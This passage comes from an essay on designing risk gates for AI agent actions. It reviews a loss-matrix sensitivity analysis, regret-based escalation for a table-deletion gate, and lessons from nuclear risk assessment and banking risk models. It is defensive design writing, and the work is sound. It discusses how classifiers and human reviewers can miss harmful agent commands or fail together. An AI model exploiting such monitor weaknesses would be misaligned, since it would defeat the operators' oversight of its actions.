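Derner recalculated the decisions under ten other loss matrices. Four set the loss from executing an unsafe instruction to 5, 10, 50 or 100, and four multiplied the whole "ask" row by 0.5, 1.5, 2 or 3. The other two raised the losses for refusing or asking. CATWAY needed no refitting, because its probabilities don't depend on the losses.

The first four matrices show how the pseudo-count and the losses interact. The threshold for a unanimous vote is 10 / (u + 4), where u is the loss from executing an unsafe instruction. The last two columns give the losses in the new domains, averaged over all six configurations.

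| Unsafe execution | Threshold | Configurations above it | Vote-only gate | CATWAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.051 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.117 | 0.052 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 3 | 0.149 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.224 | 0.091 |

CATWAY has no such jump because the risk scores can vary even when the votes are unanimous. But outside the household domain, much of its advantage over the vote-only gate comes from setting the unsafe loss at 20 or more.

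Derner also compared CATWAY with a direct prompt, the prompt that stated the losses, and an agent without a gate, each in six configurations. Under every matrix, CATWAY had the lower loss in at least 17 of the 18 comparisons on household instructions and at least 15 in the new domains. The ranking held less often on TRUST-NAV, where CATWAY had the lower loss in only 8 comparisons when the loss for asking a question was halved, and in 12 when the loss for an unsafe execution was 100. TRUST-NAV contains no unsafe instructions, so extra caution about them brings no benefit.

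When the loss for asking a question was halved, the prompt that stated the losses did better than CATWAY on TRUST-NAV, with an average loss of 0.112 against 0.159. It did so even though Derner had not updated the prompt, which still contained the original losses. Outside the household domain, a conformal rule, which acts only when a single label remains plausible, roughly matched or beat CATWAY under every matrix. Derner also repeated the selection among the variants under each of the eleven matrices, including the original. CATWAY ranked first under five of them, and a different combination that also used the ambiguity, infeasibility and risk scores ranked first under the other six.

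The results are good evidence that CATWAY beats simple prompts on household instructions for a wide range of losses. They aren't evidence that the losses themselves are right, because each comparison scores the gates with the same matrix that CATWAY uses to decide. Derner calls the matrix a stated preference and writes that the analysis "does not replace an elicitation with operators of a real cell".

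### Inputs that never vary

Derner's sensitivity analysis tested ten loss matrices, but all of them kept the loss at 5 for executing an ambiguous instruction and 3 for executing an infeasible one, so it doesn't show how the results depend on these two values. Lowering the 5 to 3 would raise the vote-only threshold to 0.455, and Gemma's gate would again start executing instructions.

The ranges can also be hand-set. In the deletion example, varying the prior by a factor of four puts its highest value at 0.8%. The example in earlier sections used 2%, which is above the break-even value, so a designer who considered 2% plausible would have found the problem by changing only the prior. Saltelli and colleagues warn that a full analysis may produce an inconveniently wide result, and that modellers may then "massage" the ranges until the result looks better. They want auditors to check whether anyone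 has shrunk or inflated the uncertainty in the inputs. The designer of a gate should therefore record the source of each range, ideally before calculating which decisions it produces.

Harms that the model leaves out are harder to catch, because no range for the existing inputs would bring them into the analysis. The deletion gate treats each request separately and has no input for an agent that repeats one mistaken deletion across 50 tables. All eleven of Derner's matrices assign a loss of 0 to executing a clear instruction, even if the robot drops the pan. Derner checked the robots' plans but never ran them, so the tests couldn't reveal such accidents either. Somebody has to think of these harms or find them in incident records.

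### When reasonable inputs disagree

If every defensible combination of inputs leads to the same action, the gate should take that action. If different combinations lead to different actions, the designer needs a rule for choosing, such as averaging each action's cost over the combinations. In the deletion example, approval costs $12.51 on average over the designer's ranges. A review costs $15, so a gate that can escalate would still approve.

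That average relies on the assumed distribution, and an error in the prior or the loss applies to every request. If both are at the top of their ranges, a thousand approvals cost about $110,000, compared with $15,000 for reviewing them all. A more cautious rule uses regret, the difference between an action's expected loss and that of the best action for the same inputs. With a perfect reviewer, the figures are:

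| Action | Both inputs lowest | Both inputs highest | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | $0.43 | $110 | $95 |
| Deny | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Escalate | $15 | $15 | $15 |

Escalation has the smallest maximum regret, so it is a sensible default when the ranges are guesses, but this depends on how many harmful requests reviewers catch. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, escalation costs $110 when both inputs are high, and denial has the smallest maximum regret. Reviewers would have to catch at least 68% for escalation to cost less than denial in that case.

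The designer also has to keep the set of inputs small enough to be useful. If it includes every value anyone can imagine, nearly all requests will fall into the disputed region and overwhelm the reviewers. Each value in the set should be traceable to a named person or a record.

Escalation can be temporary if the operator uses it, along with checks on blocked requests, to measure the prior. Even if the loss is still as high as $80,000, the gate can stop escalating once the operator has good evidence that the prior is below about 0.11%, because the expected cost of approval is then less than the $15 review.

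## What safety engineering learned about quantitative risk assessment

Nuclear and chemical engineers had to deal with rare harms long before designers of AI gates did. A reactor has to be safe before it has any record of accidents, so since the 1960s engineers have calculated accident probabilities from the failure rates of parts. This is called quantitative risk assessment or, in the nuclear and space industries, probabilistic risk assessment. Outside reviewers have since examined some of the results, and in a few cases several teams have independently assessed the same plant.

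### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with one event and follows what could happen next. For the coding agent that asks to delete a table, suppose that 2% of such requests are harmful, the classifier passes 17% of the harmful ones, an inattentive reviewer approves 86.4% of those, and 10% of attempts to restore the data from a backup fail. Multiplying the probabilities along this branch (0.02 × 0.17 × 0.864 × 0.10) shows that about 3 requests in 10,000 end with data lost for good.

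A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. Data are permanently lost if the agent deletes a table in use *and* the backup is unusable. The backup is unusable if the backup job has stopped (say 4%) *or* the stored copy is corrupt (6%), which together give roughly the 10% above. An "and" multiplies probabilities, and an "or" roughly adds them when they are small.

Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, or if each probability takes the earlier failures into account. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) describes an assessment that put the chance of a mechanical containment system failing when needed at 1 in 10⁷². The analysts assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. A one-in-a-million chance of failure for each bolt would give that result. But if there is also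 a one-in-a-million chance that a bad batch of steel makes all twelve fail, the system's chance of failure is about one in a million.

When a single cause makes several safeguards fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rae and colleagues cite a review of 609 aircraft accident and incident reports that could confirm a common-cause failure in 11% of them. A gate's classifier and its reviewer can also fail together if both rely on the agent's own description of what it is about to do.

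### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The first full-scale quantitative risk assessment was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. Some officials had doubts before it began, including the regulator Stephen Hanauer. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

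The study put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Operating experience couldn't confirm a number that low. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which by the rule of three supports an upper limit of only about 1% a year. The study's estimate was about 200 times lower, and the support for that difference had to come from the trees.

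The NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the logic of the trees sound. They couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain the error bounds were "greatly understated", because there was too little data on many components, there was no good way to quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistical methods were wrong. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check them.

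Some of the errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the study did not account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Other errors made reactors look safer than they were, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study had concluded. The reviewers could not determine which errors were larger.

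The nuclear industry's own reviewers were more favourable to the study, except on its error bounds. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, prepared by the contractor Science Applications, concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Both reviews found that the study had claimed too much precision, but only the industry's concluded whether the risk estimate was probably too high or too low.

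Lewis and colleagues recommended that the NRC keep the method and use it to set priorities for research and inspection, but avoid using it for absolute probabilities unless there were adequate data and the analysts could quantify the uncertainty. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

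The case for using it to set priorities soon became stronger. The study had identified small coolant leaks, operating disturbances and human error as important contributors to risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Six months later, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. This was the kind of accident the study had identified as important, though a single accident can't settle whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was right.

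Later assessments still left out some failures, which in effect gave them a probability of zero. In a 2000 critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that nuclear risk studies assumed that ageing causes no damage and that reactor vessels can't fail. Yet embrittlement of the reactor vessel had already forced the Yankee Rowe plant to shut down.

### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

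Estimates can also differ widely inside one organisation. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. In his appendix to the accident commission's report, he wrote that the answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher probabilities and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA would expect to lose one Shuttle in nearly three centuries of daily launches.

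The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and two of those flights ended in disasters that killed fourteen people in total. The chance of two or more losses was about 39% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was right. Few disputes over the probability of a rare event get such a clear answer.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

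Most plants have no such record, so researchers have compared assessments with one another. In the European ASSURANCE project (1998–2001), seven teams from different countries assessed the same ammonia storage plant. They received the same documents, visited the site once and could ask the staff questions. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results.

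Six teams calculated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. For some accidents, the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. The coordinators then fixed several assumptions, such as the length of pipe to consider and the number of deliveries a year, and the teams recalculated. This table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after:

| Accident | First round | With common assumptions |
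|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Refrigerated storage tank breaks | 100 | 50 |
| Truck's tank breaks | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams disagreed about the 10-inch pipe mostly because they were answering different questions. One team considered 10 metres of pipe and another 900, and they assumed very different hours of use. Lauridsen and colleagues attributed part of this to the exercise itself, because the accident descriptions were ambiguous and the teams had little contact with the plant's staff.

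One team divided the accident involving the truck's unloading arm into four causes: a mechanical break, accidental movement of the truck, a defective flange and a badly connected one. It found general failure data only for the first and had to guess the other three, which made up most of its total. That total was 350 times the next highest estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues treat it as an outlier, and the other estimates differ by a factor of 40. But the team had tried to include ordinary human mistakes, and nobody knows which estimate was closest to the truth.

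Lauridsen and colleagues write that common assumptions reduced the spread to one or two orders of magnitude for everything except the truck's unloading arm, but their table shows that the truck's tank was also an exception. The spread for the tank grew twentyfold because one team raised its estimate by a factor of more than 600, a change that Lauridsen and colleagues do not explain.

The teams also disagreed about the consequences. If a ship's tank broke, one team expected a lethal concentration of ammonia to reach 65 metres and two others expected it to reach 10 kilometres. The fraction of liquid ammonia that evaporates when it spills on water was poorly known, and the teams assumed values from 8% to 60%. For the refrigerated tank, they disagreed mainly because they interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some teams imagined all the ammonia escaping at once, while others assumed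 that the outer concrete wall would hold.

These differences would have changed decisions. The Dutch rules for new plants limited the yearly risk of death to one in a million for a person who is always at the same spot. Five teams calculated comparable contours for that limit, with average distances from 820 to 1,676 metres. If the contours were circles, two teams would have found a house one kilometre away acceptable and three would have found it too close. The spread made no difference to whether the risk of many deaths met the Dutch limit. The coordinators had placed an unrealistically dense population near the plant, and every team that calculated this risk found it above the limit.

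The teams agreed much more on how the accidents ranked by frequency than on the frequencies themselves. In the first round, nearly all six teams ranked the ship's unloading arm at or near the top and the truck's tank at the bottom. The rankings were not entirely stable, since the team that raised its estimate for the truck's tank moved it from last place to fourth.

The seventh team counted the independent failures each accident would require instead of calculating frequencies. Its ranking was completely different, because a count of barriers doesn't measure how good each barrier is. A designer who counts a classifier, a reviewer and a backup as three layers of protection makes the same mistake.

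### A hydrogen filling station

*Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, describes a later exercise in which nine partners from seven countries assessed an imaginary hydrogen filling station surrounded by homes, shops and a school. Each partner first used its own approach. One team put more than 20 scenarios in the red zone of its risk matrix, even after allowing for safety equipment. Another put every scenario in the green zone, where no further precautions are needed. The two teams had divided the scales for likelihood and severity differently, so the same colour meant different risks in each matrix.

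The partners also assumed different probabilities that escaping hydrogen would not ignite, ranging from 0 to 85%. Two teams that cited the same source used 0% and 76%, although one of them also drew on a second model.

The first results varied so much that the organisers could hardly compare them, so they added a second stage in which six partners modelled four exactly specified leaks. For a leak in the compressor building, estimates of how much hydrogen would escape and how fast mostly agreed within a factor of two. But estimates of the explosion's pressure ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar, probably because some analysts assumed the walls would give way early and others assumed they would hold.

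Rae and colleagues argue that a method can't be accurate unless different people who apply it to the same plant get similar answers. Citing ASSURANCE and two other publications on benchmark exercises, they say that analysts' answers differ too much, and conclude that such assessments don't predict real accident rates. They mention differences of up to six orders of magnitude. Lauridsen and colleagues report about four, which is still enough for the argument. One of the seven teams may have been right, but the plant's owner would have had no way to know which one, and owners normally hire only one team.

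### Grading an assessment

An owner with only one assessment can at least check how it was made. Rae and colleagues list 78 flaws and sort them into levels, and an assessment is rated at the lowest level where it still has a flaw.

| Level | Flaws | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | 12 | Nobody can reconstruct how the analysts got the result | No stated purpose or system boundary; methods not described |
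| 2. Invalid | 36 | Errors in the analysis outweigh the uncertainty under study | Human error or software left out; results that exactly meet a target |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | 22 | Errors are about as large as the uncertainty under study | False independence; poor use of expert opinion |
| 4. Accurate but challengeable | 8 | Competent experts disagree, and current science can't settle it | Disputed data or extrapolation |
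| Ω. Ideal | 0 | No systematic uncertainty remains, which is unattainable | None |

Missing documentation comes first because a reviewer needs the documentation to find the other flaws. A skilled engineer can work around a known error, but only if the method is documented. The ARF gate is at level 1, since its public specification omits the values of the context factor that multiplies every risk score. RiskGate has a level 2 flaw, a verbal description that doesn't match the numbers. Its designers call a reward table conservative even though it treats both errors alike.

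Rae and colleagues compared their list with nine published peer reviews, including the one by Lewis's group, and found all but two of the flaws in at least one review. This is good evidence that the flaws are real, but weaker evidence that the list is complete, because they added a flaw whenever a source mentioned a new one. They call the ordering of the levels a hypothesis, and they don't test whether assessments at level 4 predict accidents better than those at level 2.

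A predicted rate of one accident in a million years would be difficult to test, since forty years of operation without an accident is almost no evidence for or against it. Hazard lists are easier to test. Rae and colleagues cite a study that compared hazard lists for several chemical plants with later incident records and found significant gaps in the lists, especially for failures of management and design.

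There is little other evidence on whether quantitative risk assessments are valid. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, reviewed what researchers have claimed for these assessments and what supports those claims. They note that many industries use the method but comparatively few researchers have studied its validity.

Some engineers have tried to express their confidence in a safety argument as a number. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, describe a test of twelve such methods. The testers found a case for each method in which the calculated confidence was implausible. A designer who adds a confidence score to a gate therefore has to justify that score too.

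### Informing a decision and making one

In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, the best-known defence of the method, Apostolakis (2003) argues that decisions should be "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". Engineers use what they learn from an assessment together with traditional safety requirements, and other experts review the work. This defence does not depend on the assessment's totals being accurate. His examples include nuclear plants, spacecraft and an incinerator for chemical weapons agents.

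He argues, in Rae and colleagues' summary, that people who try to put numbers on accidents learn which ones matter most and where they know too little, have to combine knowledge from different fields, and can explain the risk to others more easily. The Reactor Safety Study supports this. It found that a check valve problem was the largest single contributor to core melts in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had already dealt with it by the time of the Lewis review. Fixing it was worthwhile whether the study's overall probability was right or ten times too low.

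Rae and colleagues consider the defence plausible but untested, because nobody has compared how much a quantitative assessment improves safety with how much other safety work would have improved it for the same money.

The NRC now works this way too, combining calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds that the analysis should not depend on the decision maker's preferences, which apply only when that person makes the decision.

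Apostolakis's defence does not cover a gate that approves or denies on its own. Nobody reads the tree before the gate acts, and the gate uses only the total, which Apostolakis chose not to defend. In the table-deletion example, a gate without a reviewer denies when the probability is above 0.249%. If its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which would be good by the standards of ASSURANCE, the error could change the decision for any estimate between about 0.025% and 2.5%. The posterior of 0.347% is well inside that range.

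A designer can still benefit from drawing a tree before the gate is deployed. A tree for lost data might reveal that the agent's credentials also allow it to delete the backups, and removing that permission helps whatever the probabilities are. Prohibitions that apply regardless of the risk score serve part of the purpose of Apostolakis's traditional requirements. Escalation brings back a human reviewer, who can examine the reasons for a decision if shown more than a score.

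A gate can also rely mainly on the order of the risks. It might send the riskiest 2% of each day's requests to a reviewer, which doesn't require accurate probabilities. This fits the evidence from ASSURANCE better than a fixed threshold does, but nobody can tell from the order alone whether 2% is enough. On a day with unusually many dangerous requests, some would get through.

Lewis and colleagues allowed one exception, accepting calculated probabilities in regulation for subsystems with adequate data. A gate that has handled 100,000 file edits with known outcomes may have adequate data on file edits, even if it has no useful data on deleting production databases. It could then act automatically on the edits and leave the deletions to people.

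### Adapting the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the method for general-purpose AI systems. It keeps the older method's main steps of listing hazards, tracing the paths from each hazard to harm, estimating likelihood and severity, and recording the uncertainty. Assessors search for hazards by reviewing a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, then follow each path to its effects on society. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card and records the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, which should help an assessment avoid the flaws of level 1.

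Applied to AI, though, the method lacks its usual source of numbers. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up or model how often each one fails, and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network has no such parts. It may also fail in ways the tree omits, and further training can change its behaviour. There is little historical data on the most serious harms, and some have no precedent. Pasman and Rogers complain that failure data are scarce even in the chemical industry, where the parts are familiar, because companies fear publicity and lawsuits. AI developers have the same reasons to withhold such data.

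Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. Bands convey uncertainty better than a figure with two decimal places, but they widen when an assessor multiplies them. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the whole path has a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand. Seven teams with years of experience of ammonia tanks often failed to agree within one order of magnitude, so AI assessors may well put the same risk in different bands. Several teams could test this by assessing the same model separately.

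The paper lists quantifying rare, severe events among the strengths of the traditional method, but the method's history gives little support for this. In DNV's *Why quantify risks?*, a practitioner at a company that carries out risk assessments writes that these assessments are most uncertain when accidents are infrequent. The other listed strengths, such as finding critical scenarios and tracking uncertainty, have better support.

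Wisakanto and colleagues intend the report card to inform decisions alongside other evidence and acceptance criteria, much as Apostolakis recommends. A developer who tied its total directly to a release gate would not be using it as intended.

For gates on single actions, the safeguards around the model are easier to divide into parts than the model itself. An operator can measure how often backups restore, how often the classifier misses a harmful command and how often permissions block one, then check whether these safeguards tend to fail together. The operator still doesn't know how often the model will propose a harmful action, and a model update can change that rate suddenly.

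## What finance learned about risk models

A gate that handles thousands of routine requests a day is more like a bank's trading desk than a reactor. The desk learns its profit or loss every evening, so the bank can compare its risk model with outcomes about 250 times a year. Banks must also hold capital (money of their own that can absorb losses) against fraud, software failures and other rare events, and their models of these events had the same problem as the engineers' models.

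### Value at risk and its backtest

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability. If the one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, the model gives a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million in a day.

The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, lets banks use their own models to set capital for trading losses if the models pass a backtest. In the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996), a day on which the loss is larger than the VaR is an exception. An accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. Supervisors multiply the bank's risk figure by a factor that rises with the number of exceptions. The last two columns give the chance that a model lands in each zone:

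| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Accurate model | Model exceeded on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.40–3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

A model that has bad days twice as often as it should therefore stays in the green zone in 44% of years. The Committee pointed out that no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low with 250 observations. In the yellow zone, a bank's capital requirement rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound.

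The current version, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps the same zones with multipliers from 1.5 to 2. It also applies the test to each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level has to use a standard formula instead of the bank's model. If the bank can't compute the day's profit or the day's VaR, that day counts as an exception. ARF does the opposite and counts an unavailable signal as zero.

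This works because the outcomes are frequent and arrive quickly, so the table is useless for a harm expected once in a thousand years. It would apply to 250 independent agent requests if a gate had given each one a 1% probability of harm and someone found out which ones did harm.

### What counting exceptions leaves out

The backtest measures how often losses exceed the VaR but gives very little information about how large those losses are. Two banks that each have a VaR of $10 million and three exceptions are both in the green zone, even if one lost $11 million each time and the other lost $500 million each time. The 1996 framework tells supervisors that larger exceptions are more worrying, but the zones depend only on the count.

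Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash. The position earns $100,000 on 99.5% of days and loses $100 million on the other 0.5%, so it loses about $400,000 a day on average. Its 99% VaR shows no loss because the chance of a loss is below 1%. The position would average 1.25 exceptions a year and stay in the green zone in about 99% of years.

Because of this weakness, the current Basel rules set capital from expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, instead of VaR. The formal backtest still counts VaR exceptions, since a year contains too few very bad days to test the average loss on them.

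Nassim Taleb, then a derivatives trader, and Philippe Jorion, a finance professor, had argued about this in the magazine *Derivatives Strategy* in 1997, ten years before the crisis:

| Question | Taleb | Jorion |
|---|---|---|
| Can VaR measure the risk that matters? | No, because nobody can scientifically estimate the risk of rare events | It measures the range of losses at a stated confidence level and was never meant to describe the worst case |
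| What does it do to the people who use it? | False precision encourages them to build up larger positions | Computing it forces them to collect their positions and face their exposure |
| Is a flawed number better than none? | No, a pilot with a faulty altimeter is worse off than one who looks out of the window | Yes, if they know its limits and also use other methods, such as stress tests |

Goldman Sachs later supplied evidence for both Jorion and Taleb. According to The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009), the bank's VaR and other indicators began to suggest in December 2006 that something was wrong. The bank investigated, and by the summer of 2007 it had avoided the mortgage losses that were hitting its rivals. This is roughly what Jorion hoped for, and it resembles Apostolakis's idea of risk-informed decisions, because people investigated the number instead of simply obeying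 it. But in August 2007 one of Goldman's own funds suffered losses that were practically impossible according to its models, which supports Taleb, who calls VaR "a fraud" in the same article.

### The 25-standard-deviation days

*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2011) quotes David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, who described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" when a Goldman fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year.

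Under a normal distribution, a one-day loss that large should happen once in 6 × 10¹²⁴ lifetimes of the universe, according to a calculation by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England in *Extremely Improbable Events Happen All the Time* (2009). Dowd and colleagues, quoted in lukenotricks (2010), compare the probability to that of winning the UK National Lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. They concede that Goldman may just have been unlucky, though "to an extent that strains credibility".

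The absurd number comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the distribution. If daily returns instead follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails, a loss of 25 standard deviations happens about once in 300 years. Nobody could tell which distribution is right from a few quiet years of returns, because the two differ most in the probability of extreme losses, and those years contain none.

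A fatter tail still doesn't explain several such days in a row. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who reconstructed the episode, thought the most likely cause was a large fund selling its shares quickly. Other funds with similar computer-driven strategies held the same shares, so they lost money too and began selling. A model fitted to past prices has no input for how many competitors hold the same positions.

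Goldman had a similar surprise in January 2015, when the Swiss central bank removed the cap it had placed on the franc's value in 2011. Kay (2015) reports in *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models* that Viniar's successor called the franc's jump a 20-standard-deviation event. Recent price data mostly reflected the cap, so they couldn't show how far the franc would move without it. Similarly, an agent's clean record under strict permissions doesn't show how it will behave if the operator relaxes them.

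### AAA securities that defaulted

Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) failed on a much larger scale. A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in order of priority, so investors in the senior slice lose money only after losses have wiped out the junior slices. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's AAA rating, its highest, implied a 0.12% chance of default over five years. About 28% of the AAA-rated CDOs defaulted, more than 200 times the implied rate.

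The senior slice's safety depends on the bonds not defaulting together. Suppose a pool has 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, and the senior slice loses money only if more than 15 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 27,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country, and each bond's chance of default is 32% if prices fall and 2% if they don't. Each bond still has a 5% chance of default overall, but the senior slice now has a 10% chance of a loss. Assuming independence here is the same mistake as in the example of the twelve restraining bolts, except that the shared cause of failure is the housing market instead of a bad batch of steel.

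The rating agencies allowed for correlation between defaults, commonly with a formula called a Gaussian copula, but they took the correlations from decades without a nationwide fall in house prices. *Reining in capital models is bad for risk management*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, names the copula and VaR among the models that failed to anticipate the crash, but argues against giving up on models. It suggests that some of the blame may belong to users who didn't understand the models' limits.

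### How banks modelled operational risk

Operational risk is the closest parallel to the risk from AI agents. It covers losses from failed processes, people and systems, and from external events such as fraud. If a bank's coding agent deletes a production table, the bank has suffered an operational loss. The term became popular after 1995, when a trader's hidden bets bankrupted Barings Bank. Most operational losses are small, but a few are enormous, and any one bank has had hardly any of those.

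Under the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (AMA), introduced in 2004, a bank could, with its supervisor's approval, set its capital for operational risk equal to the output of its own model. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) describe the most common kind of model in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*. The bank sorted its losses into up to 56 cells, one for each combination of eight business lines and seven types of event. In each cell it fitted one distribution to the number of losses in a year and another to their size. To simulate one year, a computer drew a number of losses for each cell, drew a size for each loss, and added up the sizes. The bank's capital was the yearly total that its losses had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding, according to the model.

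Basel's rules required only five years of the bank's own loss data, or three when it first adopted the method. Banks had to supplement this data with other sources. MetricStream's *OpRisk Modelling for Regulatory Compliance* (2013) lists these as losses at other firms, scenario analysis, and factors describing the business environment and internal controls. For a scenario, managers might estimate how often unauthorised trading would cost the bank more than €100 million. The modellers could treat this estimate as extra data, use it as a prior, or use it to adjust the final result. The bank had to document the weight it gave each source, but it chose the weights itself.

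A simulation by Peters and colleagues shows how much depended on such choices. The simulated bank is medium-sized and has about 1,000 losses a year, ten of which come from a long-tailed lognormal distribution. Raising σ, the parameter that determines the length of the tail, from 2.5 to 2.8 increases the bank's average yearly loss by a third, from €136 million to €181 million, but triples the once-in-1,000-years loss, from €1.8 billion to €5.5 billion.

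That result comes almost entirely from a single event. Ten long-tailed losses a year make 10,000 in 1,000 years, so the capital is close to the size that one such loss in 10,000 exceeds. For a lognormal distribution this is

exp(μ + 3.72σ)

where μ, the average of the logarithm of the losses, is 12 in this case. The formula gives €1.8 billion and €5.4 billion, very near the simulated totals. Because σ is in the exponent, a small error in it becomes a large error in the capital.

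In five years the bank would see only about 50 of these losses. Even if it knew that the distribution was lognormal, it could estimate σ only with a standard error of about 0.25, so it could barely distinguish 2.5 from 2.8 using its records. It would have to rely on the managers' scenario to choose between them. A loss above €100 million happens about once in 20 years if σ is 2.5 and about once in nine years if it is 2.8. Few managers could defend one of those frequencies over the other, yet the choice makes a difference of €3.6 billion in capital.

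No backtest could show whether the bank's loss estimate was right either. If its once-in-1,000-years loss were really a once-in-20-years loss, the bank would still have a 77% chance of getting through five years without exceeding it. The bank also had a reason to prefer the lower estimate, because it would then have to hold less capital.

### Why Basel withdrew the models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the AMA. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) says the method's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices made banks' capital figures hard to compare and reduced confidence in them. Others had complained for years that banks' private assumptions produced widely different capital levels, as Risk.net reported in *AMA uncertainty hindering widespread adoption among banks*. Hinchliffe, in *The death of one thousand flowers or the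 AMA reborn?*, agrees that banks were partly at fault but argues that regulators' failures also undermined the method.

The final standard of December 2017 starts from a bank's size, measured by its income and expenses, and takes 12% to 18% of that measure. A multiplier then raises or lowers the result according to the bank's average losses over the past ten years. Each country may switch off the multiplier, and the European Union has done so. Here is what the standard would require from the simulated bank, which has a size measure of €2 billion, if its ten-year average equalled its true average:

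| | σ = 2.5 | σ = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Once-in-1,000-years loss | €1,841 million | €5,457 million |
| Capital, counting past losses | €516 million | €563 million |
| Capital, ignoring past losses | €270 million | €270 million |

The new formula's result hardly changes when the extreme loss triples, and in the European version it doesn't change at all. But anyone with the bank's accounts can check the calculation, and the bank can't lower the result by choosing a different tail distribution.

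Peters and colleagues wanted to keep the AMA and standardise how banks used it. They objected that the new approach ignores scenarios, data from other firms and information about a bank's controls, so better controls don't reduce a bank's capital requirement until its losses fall. They also simulated the 2016 proposal and found that a large bank's requirement could more than double from one year to the next even though its risk hadn't changed. This is a fair criticism of the formula, but it also weakens the case for the AMA, because if ten years of losses are too erratic to keep a simple formula stable, five years can't support a reliable estimate of a much rarer loss.

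Critics also complain that the reform failed in its aim of making banks' figures comparable. In Risk.net's *Revised SMA could allow banks to ignore past op risk losses*, Dimitris Bartzilas of Credit Suisse says that "simplicity won the day" and that letting countries choose makes the figures hard to compare again. He and many of the other critics worked on operational risk models, so they had something to lose, but the complaint is factually correct.

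A developer who estimates the probability that releasing its own model will cause a catastrophe is in much the same position as a bank under Basel's Advanced Measurement Approach, since both benefit from a low estimate. The scenario workshops may still have been worth holding, because managers who imagine a rogue trader may notice that nobody checks the trader's records. But the experience with Basel is evidence against using the resulting estimate as the limit, at least when whoever supplies it also benefits from it.

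### What US supervisors ask of a model

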